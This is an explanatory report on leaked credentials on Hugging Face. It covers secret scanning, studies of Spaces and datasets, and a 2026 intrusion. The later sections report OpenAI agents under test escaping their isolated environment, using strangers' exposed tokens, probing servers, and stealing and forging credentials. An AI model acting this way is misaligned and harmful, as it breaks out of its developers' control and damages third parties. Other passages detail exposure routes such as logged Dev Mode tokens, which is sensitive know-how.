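Hugging Face scans each push with TruffleHog, a program made by Truffle Security. TruffleHog looks for text that has the form of a credential, then tries it on the service that issued it. It covers many services besides Hugging Face. According to *Secrets Scanning*, Hugging Face emails the user only about credentials that pass this test. A network error can make a working key fail the test, and then the user gets no email. Users can also turn the emails off.

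The alert email goes to the person who pushed the file, who may not own the credential. Someone who uploads a large collection of scraped web pages could be alerted to a stranger's Amazon key, which they would be unable to cancel.

Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository or storage bucket of an organization on the Enterprise plan, according to Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Truffle Security's account of a 2026 scan. Other users have to act on the email themselves.

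Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can revoke it. Someone could misuse this to break the owner's programs, but anyone with the token could already do worse by using it. Hugging Face also lets administrators of organizations on its paid plans require members to use fine-grained tokens and to get each one approved before it works.

Hugging Face said in 2024 that it would end the classic read and write tokens, but it does not appear to have done so. One of the working tokens in the 2026 scan had write access to a whole account. The head of product at an AI infrastructure startup had left it in the startup's own dataset.

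### Credentials in the code of Spaces

Gu and colleagues collected data on 938,602 public Spaces between September 2024 and December 2025. About one in seven, or 132,853, used Hugging Face's storage for secrets, with 253,755 secrets saved in total. The researchers could count these secrets, which were in use rather than leaked, because Hugging Face shows their names on public Spaces so that anyone who copies a Space knows which values to supply. The count leaves out private Spaces, but it gives some idea of how much an intruder could find in the store. Hugging Face never gave such a figure for 2024.

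Other developers were still typing credentials into their code. The researchers used a different scanner, KeySentinel, and found 2,934 different hard-coded tokens in the source code of 3,209 Spaces, or about one Space in 290. Some developers had pasted the same token into several Spaces. The researchers also found 357 tokens in container images, the packaged programs that Hugging Face runs. A developer who builds on someone else's image can pick up a credential that isn't in the Space's own code, so a scan of pushed files would probably miss it.

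Gu and colleagues show that scanning had not cleared the code of public Spaces of strings that look like credentials. They also conclude that many tokens escaped TruffleHog, but their evidence does not quite show this. They do not report testing whether the tokens worked, and Hugging Face sends no alert about a token that fails its test. Hugging Face may also have found some of the working tokens and emailed developers who did nothing. The most common find across the study's three platforms was a type of private cryptographic key, with 662 cases, and a scanner often has no obvious service on which to test such a key. Only 125 of the finds were Hugging Face tokens.

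### Secrets in the logs

To estimate how many public Spaces exposed secrets in their logs, the researchers searched for programs that read a secret and pass it to a function that writes to the log. They flagged 936 Spaces, checked a random 500 by hand, and confirmed a leak in 94.

If the unchecked Spaces are like the checked ones, the total is 936 × 94/500, or about 176. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 155 to 200. Many of the false alarms were programs that printed only part of a key, such as its first five characters. Others printed the whole key only when a request to another service failed, so some of those could later become real leaks.

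The estimate covers only the Spaces that the search flagged. To check for missed leaks, the researchers examined by hand 100 unflagged applications that used secrets, wrote logs and also ran system commands, and found two more leaks. They took this as a sign that the search missed little. But 30,876 applications in the study used secrets and wrote logs, and if 2% of the unflagged ones leaked, that would add about 600 leaks, over three times the 176 in the main estimate. Two cases are too few to support either conclusion, so 176 is better read as a minimum than as the total.

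The study also found 138 applications that logged credentials visitors had typed in, such as OpenAI keys. This put visitors at risk, and they would have no way of noticing it.

Hugging Face's Dev Mode lets developers edit a running Space in a browser, using a temporary token to open the editor. Of 1,807 public Spaces with Dev Mode on, 15 wrote that token to their logs. An outsider who read it in time could have changed the code and taken every secret the Space held. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official application for training models, logged the same way, and users had made 32,678 public copies of it. Turning on Dev Mode in any of those copies would have created the same risk.

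### Old Gradio versions and what Hugging Face fixed

The study's count of 139,475 applications with old Gradio flaws combines Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese platform. The researchers checked each application's Gradio version against a public vulnerability database, looking for five flaws that could let an outsider run commands. More than 113,000 of the applications had at least two of these flaws.

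Version numbers are easy to collect for hundreds of thousands of programs, but they show only that the faulty code is present. Proving that each program is open to attack would mean attacking it, and the researchers tested suspected flaws only on their own copies. A given Space may not use the affected feature or may hold no secrets, or the firewall rules Hugging Face added in June 2024 may block the attack. The number of Spaces running faulty versions is therefore good evidence that developers do not upgrade, but much weaker evidence of how many secrets an attacker could get.

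Flaws in developers' own code can have the same effect. The researchers flagged 1,442 places where a visitor's input seemed to reach a system command. They checked 300 and confirmed 83, which suggests about 400 of the flagged places are real flaws. They also found 27 applications with back doors. When a user copies such a Space and adds secrets to the copy, the back door can read them. The platforms had removed eight of the 27 by the time the paper was written.

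Hugging Face fixed "multiple issues" that the researchers reported and paid them $2,369 in rewards. The paper does not list these issues, but the exposure of logs was not among them. The researchers write that it had not yet been fixed and that they therefore left it out of their 643 warning emails to developers. A developer who had stored a key correctly but printed it by accident could therefore be warned about the printing without learning that strangers could read the logs.

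### Credentials in public datasets

Truffle Security's scan covered datasets, which Gu and colleagues had left out. The company copied about 815,000 public dataset repositories, including every branch, and converted compressed and specialized formats into plain text. It then ran TruffleHog on 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes and tested each possible credential with its provider. Ayrey reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of the repositories, so it probably missed some credentials.

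Most of the credentials had first leaked elsewhere. A developer publishes a key on GitHub or pastes it into a chatbot, someone collects that text into a dataset, and other people build new datasets from that one. About 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and a single key appeared in 1,131. Deleting a key from the original page leaves the copies usable until someone revokes the key.

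The scan found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organization. About 700 came from text scraped elsewhere, and people had published 63 in their own datasets. Hugging Face's automatic revocation does little for either group, because the 63 belonged to accounts outside the Enterprise plan and alerts about scraped tokens go to the dataset's publisher rather than the token's owner. Ayrey also says that many owners of detected credentials never act on the emails, but gives no figure.

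Truffle Security sells secret scanning and has a partnership with Hugging Face, so it benefits when readers find the results alarming. The count is fairly solid, because a provider accepted every credential in it, but some of the conclusions are weaker. Ayrey estimates that thieves could steal "at least $920,000 a year" of AI service, assuming that each of 768 OpenAI and Anthropic keys could run up $100 a month. The true figure could be lower, because a key can pass a login test even when its account has no money in it. Ayrey acknowledges that many of the 8,594 working database logins led to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median size of one common type of database was 2.8 megabytes. But some leaks were serious, including one credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

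### Why the counts do not form a trend

Put in order of date, the counts seem to show leaks growing more than a hundredfold since Lasso's 1,681. They measure different things:

| Study | Where it looked | What it counted | Tested? | Total | Hugging Face tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 2023 | Code on GitHub and the Hub, through their search functions | Hugging Face tokens | Yes | 1,681 | 1,681 |
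| Gu and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Source code of public Spaces | Credentials for many services | Not reported | 2,934 | At most 125 |
| Ayrey, 2026 | Full contents of public datasets | Credentials for many services | Yes | 221,303 | 787 |

Comparing only the Hugging Face tokens makes leaks appear to fall, but this comparison is no more reliable. Most of the tokens Lasso found were apparently on GitHub, which neither later study searched directly. The Hub also grew several times over between the first study and the last, so leaks would have increased even if users were no more careless. Showing a trend would require repeating one of these searches in the same places with the same method.

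### Exposed tokens and the account hijackings of May 2026

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and using websites on their own, were the first known to misuse exposed Hugging Face tokens in these events. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was training and testing them.

On May 13, 2026, an agent could not find a protein database file it needed. In its technical report on the later break-in, OpenAI writes that the agent guessed the file might have come from Hugging Face and searched for it there with a user's token that was already public. On May 26, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. One of the agents then set up a Space that relayed web traffic.

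In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters of evidence that the agents had also taken over two users' accounts and, from May 13, used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. This looked like a search for a way in. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's, according to the Reuters story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Nobody found evidence that the probing succeeded or that it was part of the July break-in.

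An exposed token probably gave access in at least one of the two cases. OpenAI told Reuters that it had already disclosed the May 13 event in its report, which describes one public token on that day but not how agents got into a second account. The word "hijacked" may also overstate what happened, since using someone's token does not lock the owner out. Hugging Face, which had recently agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia, did not respond to Reuters.

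### The July 2026 intrusion

In July, agents got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and reached the public internet. They went to Hugging Face to look for material that would help with the tests.

On July 10, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the Hub, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. Truffle Security was counting leaks of this kind, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face's scanner had flagged any of the 14. The credentials did not give access to the company's internal systems. To get in, the agents needed flaws in the servers that process datasets. Anyone with a free account can upload a dataset, so the stolen tokens may only have saved the agents from having to create an account.

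On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers return files from its disk. One file listed the server's environment variables. Like those of a running Space, these variables held usable credentials, in this case for Hugging Face's production systems. Over the next two days, agents collected more credentials, including some for cloud services, private code and the staff messaging system.

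Some of what they took was more powerful than any user's token. According to OpenAI, an agent used Hugging Face's signing material, the secret data that proves a token is genuine, to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. The user could not have prevented this by keeping their own tokens secure.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to "several credentials used by our services". The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. This seems to have worked at least in part, since Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files on July 20 by the time OpenAI contacted the company.

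Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published software packages were clean. The agents did use public datasets on the Hub to pass commands and store stolen data, but this is compatible with Hugging Face's account because adding files is different from altering a model that other people download. However, Hugging Face made its statement four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible, and was still working out whether customers' data had been affected.

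### How the disclosure compared with 2024

Both notices appeared within days of detection. In both cases, Hugging Face hired outside investigators, contacted law enforcement and advised users to replace their tokens.

The 2026 notice was much more informative. Hugging Face explained that the intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the processing system, and that it had since closed this route. Users could therefore tell that the fault was not in their own code, which nobody could in 2024. The company also said that the intruder had moved through internal systems over a weekend, so users knew which days of account activity to check.

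Eleven days later Hugging Face published a detailed follow-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which explains how the agents got in and moved between systems and gives examples of the commands they ran. No comparable account of the 2024 breach seems to exist. In 2026 Hugging Face had good evidence, including a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which it analyzed with an AI model in hours. OpenAI, which owned the agents, also came forward, and its report supplied details that a victim can rarely get, such as where the agents had found the 14 tokens.
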